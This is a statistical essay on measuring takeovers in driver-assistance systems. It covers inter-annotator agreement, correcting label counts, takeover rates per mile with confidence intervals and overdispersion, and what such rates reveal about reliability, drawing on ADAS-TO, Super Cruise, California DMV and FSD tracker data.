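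### The ADAS-TO audit

Wang and Zhou report that a blind relabelling of 325 clips gave the same scene label, such as turn or lane change, for 258 of them (79.4 percent). Kappa was 0.53, which is moderate agreement by a common rule of thumb. They don't give the chance agreement, but it follows from the other two numbers and is about 56 percent, since (0.794 − 0.53) ÷ (1 − 0.53) = 0.56. The reviewers therefore achieved about half of the 44 points of agreement possible beyond chance.

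The 56 percent is hard to reconcile with five scene labels. If both reviewers used the labels in the same proportions as the whole dataset, they would agree by chance on only 27 percent of clips, and 79.4 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. If they decided only whether a clip belonged in the group for continued lane keeping or car following, chance agreement would be about 53 percent and kappa 0.56. The audit may therefore have checked only that decision, or most of the 325 clips may have come from one class. Wang and Zhou don't say which labels they compared or how they chose the clips.

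With 325 clips, the true agreement is between about 75 and 84 percent, and kappa is between about 0.43 and 0.63. These ranges account only for sampling error, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because clips from the same driver tend to be similarly hard or easy to label.

The research team did the audit itself and didn't record who reviewed each clip. Some reviewers may have relabelled their own clips, which would test whether one person is consistent, not whether different people agree. Colleagues also develop shared habits that aren't in the written criteria, so an outsider working only from those criteria would probably agree with them less often.

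Wang and Zhou also do not report agreement for each class. If the overall disagreement rate of 20.6 percent held in every class, about 1,280 of the 6,206 takeovers in their main analysis would get a different label on a second viewing. The true number could be much lower or higher, since a turn at a junction is easier to recognise than a gentle merge.

### Checking a program against experts

Wang, Xu and colleagues audited the earlier version of ADAS-TO differently. They had written a program to separate planned endings, such as turns and stops, from takeovers forced by a system limit or an outside risk. Four experts independently reviewed the same 500 clips, using the video and vehicle signals. The majority decided the label, and the experts discussed two-two splits until they agreed.

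The program matched the experts' label in 420 clips (84.0 percent). The experts agreed with 90.2 percent of its "planned" labels but only 77.1 percent of its "forced" labels. Most mismatches involved both a manoeuvre and a risk, such as a lane change that looked like a reaction to nearby traffic. Separate fields for why assistance had to end and why it ended at that moment would remove some of these disputes.

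The 84 percent measures the program's agreement with the experts, but Wang, Xu and colleagues don't report how often the four experts agreed with each other before voting. If the experts split three to one on many clips, the reference labels are uncertain. The published percentages also don't fit the stated sample of 250 clips of each predicted type, since 90.2 percent of 250 isn't a whole number. They fit a split of 264 and 236 exactly.

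### What other studies report

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 drivers who each used a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. Trained annotators coded glances, hands and other activities frame by frame around 3,858 reminders to pay attention. A second, senior annotator reviewed a random 30 percent of the clips, and the annotation lead reviewed another 10 percent. These reviews probably caught many mistakes, but in describing the process the team gives no agreement figure and doesn't say whether the reviewers could see the first annotator's codes.

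Russell and colleagues also give no agreement figure in their description of coding, although they prepared thoroughly. They trained their coders, used a published dictionary of definitions, and limited shifts to six hours because attention fades.

Yang and colleagues had no annotators to compare, because a program grouped their takeovers by how the car moved. Software can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. For example, when a car crossed a junction, their map software sometimes placed it on the intersecting road for one to three seconds, and the team corrected this using the road type before and after.

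High agreement between people doesn't guarantee correct labels. Mueller and colleagues couldn't reliably tell whether a driver looking at the Tesla's central screen was checking the speed or the entertainment, so they coded all such glances as driving-related. Two coders who follow that rule will agree on every glance at the screen, but both will mislabel glances at a music playlist.

### Why rare labels suffer most

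Suppose 20 of a study's 1,000 disengagements are system-initiated. A coder recognises 90 percent of these and mislabels 2 percent of the rest. The coder therefore finds 18 of the 20 but also labels about 20 driver-initiated disengagements "system". The study reports about 38 system-initiated disengagements, almost twice the true number, and fewer than half of them are real.

The table shows how the same coder would do with other mixtures of events. The last two columns compare two such coders who make their mistakes independently.

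| True system exits per 1,000 events | Labelled "system" | Share of those labels that are right | Agreement between two coders | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 460 | 98% | 89% | 0.78 |
| 200 | 196 | 92% | 93% | 0.79 |
| 20 | 38 | 48% | 96% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 24 | 18% | 96% | 0.16 |

The coders are equally skilled in every row, but the "system" label becomes less trustworthy as system exits become rarer. Simple agreement doesn't show this, because it rises as the coders agree on more driver-initiated events. With 20 true system exits, at least one coder would label about 59 events "system", but both would do so for only 17. A team should therefore report agreement on the "system" label as well as kappa.

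Rare events can also be harder to see. In Mueller and colleagues' study, the annotators couldn't code glances in 32 percent of the clips with only a first-stage reminder, often because it was dark or the driver wore sunglasses. They couldn't code them in 58 percent of the clips where the reminder escalated, or in 11 of the 16 where the car locked the driver out of Autopilot.

Some published labels for system exits have not been checked. Wang, Xu and colleagues used a program that labelled a clip "system" if it found no braking, steering or accelerator input from 0.2 seconds before the switch-off to 0.5 seconds after it. About 2,100 clips, or 13.7 percent, got this label. A clip in which the driver pressed cancel would also get it. The experts who reviewed the 500 clips judged only whether the takeover was planned, so their review gives no error rate for the "system" label.

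### Setting up the check

Annotators should code initiator, reason and conflict separately, and the team should report agreement for each. If two annotators agree on 95 percent of initiators, 80 percent of reasons and 90 percent of conflict ratings, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all three for only 68 percent of events. A reader who sees only the 68 percent can't tell that agreement is lowest on reason.

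The conflict rating needs a weighted version of kappa because its levels are ordered. Weighted kappa counts confusing "critical" with "high" as a smaller mistake than confusing "critical" with "lower". For times, such as the driver's first input, the team should report how many seconds apart the two annotators' answers were.

The team must also state whether it measured agreement by event or by video frame. A twenty-second clip at 30 frames per second has 600 frames. If one coder marks a one-second glance at a phone and the other misses it, they agree on 95 percent of the frames but disagree about whether the driver looked away. Neighbouring frames are also nearly identical, so 600 of them provide far less evidence than 600 separate events.

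A purely random sample will contain few rare events. Among the 1,000 disengagements above, a random 325 would include only six or seven true system exits. A better approach is to have a second annotator label every event the first labelled "system", plus a random sample of the others. The team then has to weight the two groups by their real sizes when calculating overall agreement.

When annotators disagree, a written rule should decide the label where possible. For this task, the initiator is whichever of the driver or the system first did something that could end assistance. Annotators can also reach a consensus through discussion, but the most senior or most confident person may get their way. The team should keep the original labels and calculate kappa from those, because the labels always match once disagreements are settled. If the disagreements lead the team to revise the codebook,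 it needs a new sample to measure agreement under the new rules.

An "unclear" label should mean only that the evidence was insufficient. In ADAS-TO, the "atypical" label covers uncertain clips together with unusual road layouts, road disturbances and data errors, so the total of 254 clips doesn't show how often the reviewers were unsure. Mueller and colleagues, by contrast, report that they could not determine how the driver ended the reminder in 733 cases (19 percent).

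Finally, the team should publish the codebook, with an example of a difficult case for each label, and a table of how often annotators chose each pair of labels. Readers can use the table to recalculate kappa and see which labels people confuse. For the ADAS-TO audit, it would show where the 56 percent came from.

### Correcting a count

If a team knows how often its coder makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true number of system exits:

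true count = (reported count − false-alarm rate × all events) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of true system exits that the coder labels correctly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of driver-initiated events that the coder labels "system". In the example, the estimate is (38 − 0.02 × 1,000) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or about 20, which is correct.

The calculation is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate when the label is rare. Suppose the team checks 318 driver-initiated events and finds that the coder mislabelled six, or 1.9 percent. That result is consistent with a true rate from about 0.9 to 4.1 percent. The corrected count is just over 30 at the low end of that range and below zero at the high end.

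Corrections can also distort comparisons between cars. Suppose that two makes each have 1,000 disengagements, including 20 true system exits, and the coder detects 90 percent of the system exits in each make. Make A's cars record presses of the cancel button and make B's don't, so the coder mislabels more of make B's driver-initiated events. The team doesn't know this and corrects both counts with the average false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent.

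| | Make A | Make B |
|---|---|---|
| True system exits | 20 | 20 |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 4% |
| Labelled "system" | 28 | 57 |
| Corrected with the average rate | 3 | 37 |

The corrected total of 40 is right, but make B now appears to have more than ten times as many system exits as make A, up from twice as many before the correction. The two makes actually have the same number. A team needs separate error rates for any groups it wants to compare, and it can't safely take them from a study with different cars or cameras.

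The rate of disagreement between two coders can't replace these error rates, because if neither coder can see the instrument cluster, both may miss the same alert and agree on the wrong label. The team has to compare the labels with better evidence, such as video of the cluster, on at least some events.

For a rare label, reviewing the flagged events again is usually safer than correcting the count. In the example, a second look at the 38 flagged events would remove most of the 20 false ones. It would also leave a cleaner set for studying how drivers respond, which correcting the count would not. System exits that the coder missed are harder to recover. If the team checks 300 of the 962 events labelled "driver" and finds no system exits, the true rate among the 962 could still be as high as about 1 percent, or up to ten missed exits.

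## Calculating takeovers per mile

After checking the labels, a team can calculate a rate by dividing the number of events by the amount of driving in which they could have happened. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* defines a rate as the average count per unit of exposure. The same drives can give rates that differ by a factor of a thousand, depending on which events the team counts and which miles it divides by.

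### Choosing the numerator and the denominator

The numerator of a takeover rate can be every transition out of assistance, only the exits to manual driving, only the events with one initiator, or only those with one reason. The denominator can be engaged miles, all miles or hours. Data from the Super Cruise fleet that LeBlanc and colleagues studied can illustrate most of these choices. The fleet drove about 24 million miles in all, including 1,721,398 engaged miles over 25,489 engaged hours. Drivers switched Super Cruise on 304,376 times, so there were also 304,376 disengagements. The cars issued one takeover request every 8.8 engaged minutes, or about 174,000 in total.

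| Events counted | Per 1,000 engaged miles | Per engaged hour | Per 1,000 miles of all driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every end of an engagement | 177 | 11.9 | 12.7 |
| Every takeover request | 101 | 6.8 | 7.2 |
| Requests caused by a system limit | 59 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Requests caused by a system fault | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The last two rows use the shares by cause from motorway requests with good location data for all requests. Even the top row leaves out brief steering overrides. At least one override occurred in 57 percent of engagements, so counting overrides would raise 177 to at least 278.

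A rate per engaged mile is useful for studying how the system behaves in use. A rate per mile of all driving shows how often an owner experiences a takeover, but it also changes with how much the owner uses the system. If the GM drivers had used Super Cruise twice as much under the same conditions, the rates in the last column would have doubled and those in the first would have stayed the same.

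Converting disengagements per hour to disengagements per mile requires the average speed, which was 67.5 mph in the GM fleet. The BATON recordings contain about 20 disengagements per assisted hour, which would be about 310 per 1,000 miles at 65 mph and 800 at 25 mph. The calculation also has to use only assisted hours. In *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, drivers had Level 2 features on for 7.2 minutes of an average 22.8-minute trip, so dividing by all driving time would cut the rate by about two-thirds.

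Checking a published denominator against the totals can reveal errors. LeBlanc and colleagues report an impossible median of 8,178 miles per vehicle with Super Cruise engaged. Even counting only the 1,838 vehicles that used the system on motorways, if half had driven that far, they would have covered over 7 million engaged miles, more than four times the fleet's total. The figure is probably the median for all driving.

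A rate also doesn't show how unevenly the events are spaced. The top row gives an average of one ending per 5.7 miles, but the median engagement lasted 2.6 minutes, or about 3 miles at the fleet's average speed. A minority of long engagements raises the average.

Some studies report the share of trips with at least one takeover instead of a rate. This measure is easier to understand, but it counts a trip with several takeovers the same as a trip with one. In a medical example from Glynn and Buring's *Ways of measuring rates of recurrent events* (1996), older residents of Boston had 1.75 times as many hospital admissions per person as those of New Haven, but the share with at least one admission was only 1.47 times as high, because Boston's hospitals readmitted patients more often. Similarly, a system that makes drivers take over five times on each bad trip would look better by share of trips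 than by takeovers per mile.

### Why clips cannot give a rate

Suppose two drivers each contribute 50 twenty-second takeover clips to a collection like ADAS-TO, one from 500 engaged miles and the other from 5,000. Their takeover rates are 100 and 10 per 1,000 miles, but the clips don't show this difference.

Adding clips without a takeover doesn't solve the problem if the researchers decide how many to add. Wang and Zhou analysed 1,887 episodes of closing on a vehicle ahead, and assistance ended in 16 percent of them. That share depends on how many comparison episodes they included, which was 1,272 of the 5,200 eligible. If they had kept them all, the share would have been about 5 percent. Even that wouldn't be the rate at which drivers take over in such approaches, because the eligible episodes came only from stretches with no disengagement within a minute. Wang and Zhou can still estimate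 how the odds of a takeover change with the approach, because sampling fewer comparison episodes raises the odds by roughly the same factor across approaches.

California's reporting rules for automated test vehicles avoid the problem by requiring companies to list each vehicle's monthly autonomous miles alongside its disengagements. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) uses these records to track each vehicle's disengagements. A clip collection could include a similar table, with one row for each driver and month.

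### The Super Cruise rate

The MIT study of fourteen Super Cruise drivers recorded 265 system-initiated disengagements over 5,514 engaged miles, which is 48 per 1,000 miles, or one every 21 miles.

If the 11 percent share of exits straight to manual driving held for all 265 events, there would be about 5 such exits per 1,000 miles. This extrapolates from the 187 events that the team analysed in detail, and the other 78 could easily have ended differently. The rate would be 3.8 per 1,000 miles if none of those 78 went straight to manual driving, and 18 if all of them did.

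### Two confidence intervals for the same rate

The rate needs a confidence interval because a different month of driving would have produced a different count. If the study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95 percent intervals would contain the true rate.

The simplest method assumes that the 265 events are independent and equally likely in every mile. The standard error of the count is then its square root, 16.3. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 233 to 297 events, or about 42 to 54 per 1,000 miles.

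But the events came from fourteen drivers, who had between 0 and 52 each, with a mean of 18.9 and a standard deviation of 16.5. Treating the drivers as the sample gives a standard error of 16.5 ÷ √14, or 4.4. With so few drivers, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.16, so the interval extends 9.5 events, or 50 percent, either side of the mean. Applying the same percentage to the rate gives an interval of about 24 to 72 events per 1,000 miles, four times as wide as the first.

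The choice of interval affects what a comparison seems to show. GM's count is closest to the MIT definition when it includes only requests caused by system limits and faults, about 61 per 1,000 miles. That rate is above the first interval, so a researcher using that interval would conclude that the MIT drivers' cars handed back control less often than the fleet's. The rate is well inside the second interval, which gives no reason to think the MIT and fleet rates differ.

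The second interval uses the drivers' takeover counts instead of their rates, so it ignores their unequal mileage. An example with four hypothetical drivers shows how much this can matter. Together they have 96 takeovers in 2,000 engaged miles, which is also 48 per 1,000 miles.

| Driver | Engaged miles | Takeovers | Expected at 48 per 1,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 44 | 38.4 | +5.6 |
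| 2 | 600 | 24 | 28.8 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 400 | 22 | 19.2 | +2.8 |
| 4 | 200 | 6 | 9.6 | −3.6 |

The counts range from 6 to 44, mostly because some drivers drove further, and a standard error based on the counts is 16 per 1,000 miles. Glynn and Buring recommend instead using the variation in individual rates, weighted by how long each person was observed. For these drivers, the researcher squares the differences in the last column, adds them (75.2), multiplies the sum by 4/3 because there are only four drivers, and takes the square root. The result is 10 takeovers in 2,000 miles, or a standard error of 5 per 1,000.

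Differences in mileage can also hide differences in takeover rates. If the driver with the most miles had the fewest takeovers, the rates would differ more than the counts. Without each driver's mileage, nobody can tell whether the range of 24 to 72 takeovers overstates or understates the differences in rates.

When drivers cover different distances, researchers also need to state how they combined the drivers' data. If one driver has 10 takeovers in 100 miles and another has 10 in 900, the pooled rate, which weights every mile equally, is 20 per 1,000 miles, but the average of the two drivers' rates, which weights each driver equally, is 56.

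### Overdispersion and driver terms

The first interval is based on the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that happen at a constant rate. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the mean. The Super Cruise drivers had a mean of 18.9 but a variance of 272, about fourteen times as large, an excess called overdispersion. The square root of fourteen, a little under four, accounts for most of the difference in width between the two intervals.

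Overdispersion is normal when some people are more prone to an event than others. Glynn and Buring describe a classic set of records on 414 machinists, who had 200 accidents in three months. The variance was twice the mean, and a Poisson distribution predicted too many machinists with one accident and too few with four or more. The negative binomial distribution fitted much better because it lets each person have a different underlying rate. Its variance is:

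variance = mean + k × mean²

For the Super Cruise drivers, k is about 0.7, which implies that the standard deviation of their underlying counts is about 84 percent of the mean. Some of this variation will come from differences in mileage. Recording the same fourteen drivers for much longer would help very little, because even unlimited driving would only reduce the standard error from 23 percent of the mean to about 22 percent, if the drivers kept their present differences. Halving it would take about 56 drivers.

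Zero counts are worth checking separately because a driver with no takeovers may have an unusually low rate or may hardly have used the system. In the GM fleet, 28 percent of the vehicles with at least 100 miles and some motorway driving never engaged Super Cruise. Including these vehicles lowers the takeover rate per mile of all driving but doesn't change the rate per engaged mile.

To compare systems or conditions, researchers usually fit a model with a term for each driver:

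expected takeovers on a trip = engaged miles × exp(baseline + driver term + effects of conditions)

A baseline of −3.04 corresponds to 48 takeovers per 1,000 miles. A driver with a term of 0.69 has twice that rate, so on a 25-mile trip the model predicts 2.4 takeovers instead of 1.2. The term accounts for the driver's habits, so the model doesn't treat one person's 52 events as 52 separate pieces of evidence about the car.

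Zhang, Albert and Simons-Morton (2012), in *Marginal analysis of longitudinal count data in long sequences*, tested the effect of ignoring which driver made each trip. They had records of hard stops, sharp turns and similar events from 42 newly licensed teenagers over more than 68,000 trips, and they simulated similar data for 40 drivers in which the true difference between two groups was known. When they treated every trip as independent, their 95 percent intervals contained the true difference only 11 to 17 percent of the time. When they included a term for each driver and compared those terms between the groups, the intervals contained it 93 to 95 percent of the time. A comparison between the owners of two driver-assistance systems has the same structure as the simulation.

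Driver terms aren't enough for every comparison. Zhang and colleagues also tested whether event rates changed over the course of the study, which is similar to asking whether drivers take over less as they get used to a system. With about one event per trip, intervals from a model with driver terms contained the true value only 28 to 47 percent of the time, because a driver's trips in the same week resemble each other more than trips months apart. Estimating the uncertainty from the scatter in the data raised this to about 90 percent. Wang and Zhou resample whole drivers when comparing their models, which also keeps each person's events together.

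### Allowing for road mix

Two systems can have different rates of takeovers per engaged mile because their drivers use them on different roads.

| | Freeway | City | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 in 900 miles (10 per 1,000) | 20 in 100 miles (200 per 1,000) | 29 in 1,000 miles |
| System B | 4 in 500 miles (8 per 1,000) | 90 in 500 miles (180 per 1,000) | 94 in 1,000 miles |

System B has the lower takeover rate on both kinds of road, but its overall rate is more than three times as high. Its drivers did half their assisted driving in the city, where takeovers are about twenty times as frequent with either system.

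Standardisation removes this effect by applying each system's rates to the same mix of roads. Together the two systems covered 1,400 freeway miles and 600 city miles, a mix of 70% freeway and 30% city.

- System A: 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 200 = 67 per 1,000 miles
- System B: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 180 = 59.6 per 1,000 miles

System B's rate is now 11 percent lower than System A's, but this is weak evidence that System B is better, because System A's city rate comes from only 100 miles. Even if all the events were independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference would run from 37 per 1,000 miles in B's favour to 22 in A's.

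The choice of road mix can also determine which system has the lower standardised rate. If System B's freeway rate were 15 instead of 8, B would have the lower standardised rate only in mixes with less than 80 percent freeway driving. When the ranking depends on the mix, researchers should publish the separate rates for each road type and avoid naming an overall winner.

Traffic differs as well as road type. LeBlanc and colleagues found that the odds of a driver engaging Super Cruise on a stretch of motorway were 0.38 times as high in constant congestion as in none. Seventy-three percent of engaged driving took place entirely in free-flowing traffic. Engaged miles are therefore easier than ordinary miles, and a system that drivers leave on in traffic jams will look worse than one they switch off. The mix of conditions used for standardising has to describe the engaged miles, and each system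 needs enough miles in every category, so a motorway-only system cannot be standardised to a mix that includes city streets.

Dividing the miles by road type, traffic, weather and light soon leaves categories with almost no driving. A regression model works better because it estimates the effect of each condition from all the miles. *From Lagging to Leading* (2026), a study of hard braking and crashes, uses a negative binomial model to relate the crash rate on each stretch of road to the characteristics of that stretch. Its exposure is traffic volume multiplied by the length of the stretch and the years observed. For takeovers, the exposure would be engaged miles, and the model would also need the driver terms.

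### What a published rate must state

A reader can interpret a rate of takeovers per mile, or compare it with another, only if the publication gives the following:

- the transitions that count as events, including whether drops to ACC and brief overrides count, and the minimum times on and off
- the initiators and reasons included, and the number of undetermined events
- the unit of exposure, the functions that had to be active, and the average speed if the unit is hours
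- the raw number of events and the raw exposure, as well as the rate
- the number of drivers, with the events and engaged miles of each
- whether the rate is pooled or an average across drivers
- a confidence interval, and whether the method allows for several events from one driver
- events and engaged miles for each road type, and the mix used for any standardised rate
- the vehicle models, software versions and dates of the recordings
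- any figure that the researchers extrapolated from a subset of events

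## What takeover frequency shows about system reliability

A takeover rate doesn't directly measure how reliable a system is, even when it is published with detailed context. It combines takeovers prompted by system errors with those that drivers make out of caution or preference, and it leaves out errors that drivers let pass.

### One equation with three unknowns

Once an analyst has removed planned manoeuvres such as exits, a simple model describes the takeovers that remain:

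takeovers per mile = (situations that need the driver per mile × share in which the driver acts) + unneeded takeovers per mile

A driver needs to take over when the system would otherwise do something dangerous or illegal. The system may have made an error, such as missing a stopped car, or reached a limit of its design, such as being unable to recognise red lights. The frequency of these situations comes closest to what people mean by reliability, although it also depends on the road, because a car meets more red lights in a town than on a motorway.

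How often drivers take over when a situation calls for it depends on their attention and judgement. If they do so 90 percent of the time, one such situation in ten passes without a takeover. Many of these end harmlessly, for example when a car rolls through a stop sign at an empty junction, and they leave no disengagement in the log.

A takeover is unneeded if the system would have handled the situation without it. The driver may have wanted a different speed, pressed a pedal by accident, or expected a failure that would not have happened.

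Three invented systems show how much the total can hide. Each has 20 takeovers per 1,000 engaged miles.

| System | Situations that need the driver | Share in which the driver acts | Unneeded takeovers | Total takeovers | Situations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100% | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 90% | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 40 | 40% | 4 | 20 | 24 |

System C needs its driver eight times as often as system A, but an analyst who saw only the takeover rate would rank them equal. Changes in the rate over time are just as ambiguous. If system B's drivers became less attentive and acted in 40 percent of the situations instead of 90, the rate would fall from 20 to 10. The system would appear twice as good, even though its software had not changed and the missed situations had risen from 2 to 12.

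Reason codes let analysts set aside takeovers that drivers made for preference or by accident. It is harder to separate how often the system makes errors from how often drivers take over in response. Analysts have to review driving without takeovers for errors that the driver left alone, and few studies do this.

### Estimating errors from the Porsche counts

The commuting study by Schwager and colleagues, in which drivers covered 4,334 km and explained their interventions in voice notes, allows a rough estimate of the error rate.

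| Interventions | Count | One per |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,335 | 1.3 km |
| Personal preference | 1,930 | 2.2 km |
| Traffic the system cannot handle | 802 | 5.4 km |
| Wrong sensor, traffic-sign or map input | 386 | 11 km |

Counting every intervention as an error would overstate the error rate almost ninefold. The last row is the better estimate, but it can be too high or too low.

The error rate estimated from takeovers is too low if drivers ignored some errors. For example, a driver who already planned to go slower has no reason to correct a speed limit that the car has read as too high. Some of the 93 interventions with no known reason may also have been responses to errors. If all of them were, the rate would be one error per 9 km.

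Takeover frequency overstates the danger because many of the errors only annoyed the driver. In 207 of the 386 cases, the driver corrected for an error in how the car sensed the traffic ahead. In about 46 percent of these, the car hadn't detected a vehicle, and in 7 percent it lost one too early. Together, these make about 110 cases in which the car might have failed to slow for something in front of it, or one per 39 km. In the rest of the 207, the car mostly reacted to a vehicle that no longer mattered or never had.

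The other 179 corrections concerned traffic signs or map data, and they may come from a small number of mistakes. Each participant drove the same route all week, so one wrong speed limit on the way to work could produce five corrections. The rate of one per 11 km therefore describes these commutes more than the system, and it could be very different on other roads.

### California's disengagement reports

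The best-known official takeover counts come from California, where companies test automated vehicles of Level 3 and above with a safety driver on board. Since 2014, the state has required these companies to report each year how often a driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, gives a total of more than 9 million test miles for the latest reporting year, which ended in November 2025. The reports exclude simulation, private roads, testing in other states, and vehicles operating under a commercial deployment permit.

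Miles driven per disengagement is not a reliable way to rank companies. The department says the disengagement reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One company may test on quiet suburban streets and another in a city center, and a company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait.

*Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving* (2023), by the German vehicle-inspection company DEKRA, summarises an analysis of the reports for 2014 to 2019. Drivers initiated more than 80 percent of the disengagements, because they were uncomfortable with a manoeuvre or wanted to be careful. About 75 percent nevertheless traced back to errors in the system's perception, localisation or control. The two figures are compatible because a driver can respond to a system error before the system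 disengages.

As the companies accumulated miles, system-initiated disengagements became less common and driver-initiated ones slightly more common. DEKRA's traffic psychologist, Thomas Wagner, suggests that drivers' confidence in the technology may have stalled, or that they may have learned more about its limits. In the model, the first explanation means more unneeded takeovers, and the second means that drivers take over in a larger share of the cases where they need to. Both raise the takeover rate, but only the first is a reason to discount it.

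California has now dropped its requirement to report disengagements. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine interventions. The department adopted the new rules on April 28, 2026, and its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says some provisions took effect at once while others will follow over the coming months.

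Companies must instead report system failures, meaning malfunctions or degradations that stop the automation from reliably doing its part of the driving. During testing, they must report a failure only if the test driver takes over in response to it. Industry commenters had asked for this measure, partly to avoid having to report routine deactivations. It should remove many unneeded takeovers from the count, but companies still have to judge what counts as a failure. If software misjudges a cyclist without malfunctioning and the driver brakes, the event could arguably not count.

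The new hard-braking reports leave less to judgement. They cover braking on roads with a limit of 35 mph or higher when the car decelerates at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. A car braking at just over 5 metres per second squared would need about 0.6 seconds to qualify. Wang and Zhou used the same deceleration threshold to screen takeovers for possible conflicts. However, hard braking can have causes other than system errors, such as another driver pulling out, and the reports miss steering errors.

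### Miles between interventions with FSD

California's reports never covered supervised assistance, so the most quoted figures for Tesla's FSD come from volunteers. *Elon is gambling* (Hetzner, 2025) describes the FSD Community Tracker, hosted by Elias Martinez, an early tester of the software. Drivers log problems on the car's touchscreen during a trip and upload them later, and the site recognises its top contributors each week. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has cited the tracker as evidence of progress, but Tesla does not publish its own disengagement data.

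The FSD Community Tracker calls a disengagement critical if it involves a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident, running a red light or driving on the wrong side of the road. Reasons for non-critical disengagements include being in the wrong lane, courtesy to other drivers and trouble merging. The tracker counts light taps on the accelerator separately, as interventions. The driver decides which category applies, usually without knowing what the car would have done next.

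In early 2025, Musk shared the tracker's results for version 13, which were based on only 8,000 miles of data. Electrek (2025) reported that when the mileage had almost doubled, the highway figure fell from 723 to 624 miles between disengagements. The figure for all roads was 489 miles, about 2.7 times the average of 183 for the version 12.5 updates. Tesla had promised an improvement of five to six times.

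Sixteen thousand miles at that rate contain only about 33 critical disengagements. If these were independent, the 95 percent interval would run from roughly 350 to 700 miles per critical disengagement, so the improvement could have been anywhere between two and four times. Even this small sample was large enough to cast doubt on Tesla's claim.

Road type and the choice of baseline also affected the result. Fortune (2025) reported that in Martinez's count of city driving alone, the distance between critical interventions rose from 21 to 40 miles. Part of the apparent gain on highways came from comparing version 13 with early builds of 12.5, before Tesla switched its highway driving to a neural network. The city figure and Electrek's numbers probably measure different things, because if both were based on critical disengagements, about 98 percent of the version 13 miles would have to be on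 highways.

By July 2025, the tracker's figure for version 13.2.9 was about 340 miles, according to Hetzner. Version 14 later produced much higher numbers and an apparent collapse. Roth investigates these results in a personal blog post, *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, using data extracted from the site.

| Version | Miles per critical disengagement | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5, average of all updates | 183 | Electrek |
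| 13, early 2025 | 489 | Electrek |
| 13.2.9, July 2025 | about 340 | Hetzner |
| 13.2.9, later extraction | 395 | Roth |
| 14.1, city miles only | 9,300 | Roth |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | Roth |
| 14, all updates to June 2026 | about 1,950 | Roth |

The peak of 9,300 miles came from a few early-access testers, and Roth concludes that the later fall was mostly a return to a realistic value. The arithmetic supports this, because if the peak were based on a single critical disengagement in 9,300 miles, the 95 percent interval would start at about 1,700 miles, which is below the later average for version 14.

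Roth's other tests are weaker. To check whether inexperienced drivers had lowered the average, he excluded testers with fewer than 50 miles, and the results hardly changed. But a new owner passes 50 miles within a few days, so the filter leaves most newcomers in. He also compared the same people on versions 13 and 14 and found that 12 of 17 improved or held steady, but this comparison includes only people who had at least one critical disengagement on each version. His claim that version 14 is five to eight times better than version 13 doesn't follow from his figures, since 1,950 divided by 395 is 4.9.

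A roughly fivefold improvement is still large, but it is less certain how much of it came from the software, because drivers who trust a car more may also watch it less. Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 is so good it’s making me dangerously complacent* describes how its reporter, who has tested every version of the system, changed in this way after a few weeks with version 14.

### When a takeover rate is useful

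Takeovers are far more common than crashes, so a takeover rate can quickly show whether a system has changed. Suppose a maker wants to know whether a software update reduces errors by a third. A test driver covers 1,000 km of a fixed route with each version. At the Porsche rate of one correction per 11 km, the old version would produce about 90 corrections. If the new version produces 60, the difference is 30, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 6 to 54, assuming the corrections are independent. A few weeks of driving would be enough to detect the improvement.

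Comparing two versions by crashes would take far longer than comparing them by takeovers. According to the company figures in Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km*, a Tesla driven by hand with active safety features has one major collision per 2.03 million miles. At that rate, comparing a version that has 90 such collisions with one that has 60 would take about 180 million miles of driving with each.

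The comparison works because the other two terms of the model stay roughly constant. The same drivers, on the same roads and with the same instructions, should make about as many unneeded takeovers with either version. The team should alternate the versions and, where possible, not tell drivers which one is running, since drivers who expect an improvement may wait longer before taking over. The team should change routes from time to time, because a maker that tunes its software on the test route can improve the score without improving the car elsewhere.

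To estimate how many problems an update has fixed, the tracker checks whether the same type of disengagement is reported again within 110 metres of the same place, which is roughly equivalent to repeating a fixed route. This depends on volunteers driving past again and reporting what happens, so a lack of new reports could mean that the problem is gone or that nobody returned.

Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting an application for European approval, measures performance per test, which is a better denominator than miles. The company ran more than 230,000 tests in six European cities, each one an encounter with a set road element such as a crosswalk or traffic light. The pass rate in 6,974 roundabout tests was 98.9 percent, which implies about 77 failures. Unlike a takeover rate, this shows how many roundabouts the car handled correctly. Tesla reports no safety-critical events, but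 it also decided which events were safety-critical.

That conflict of interest affects nearly every published takeover figure. Companies testing in California classified their own disengagements, and owners who enjoy the system decide which of their takeovers to call critical. Tesla also rewards its drivers for not intervening. TeslaOracle, an enthusiast website, describes a display that shows the distance since the driver last took over, and the car's app records the longest streak.

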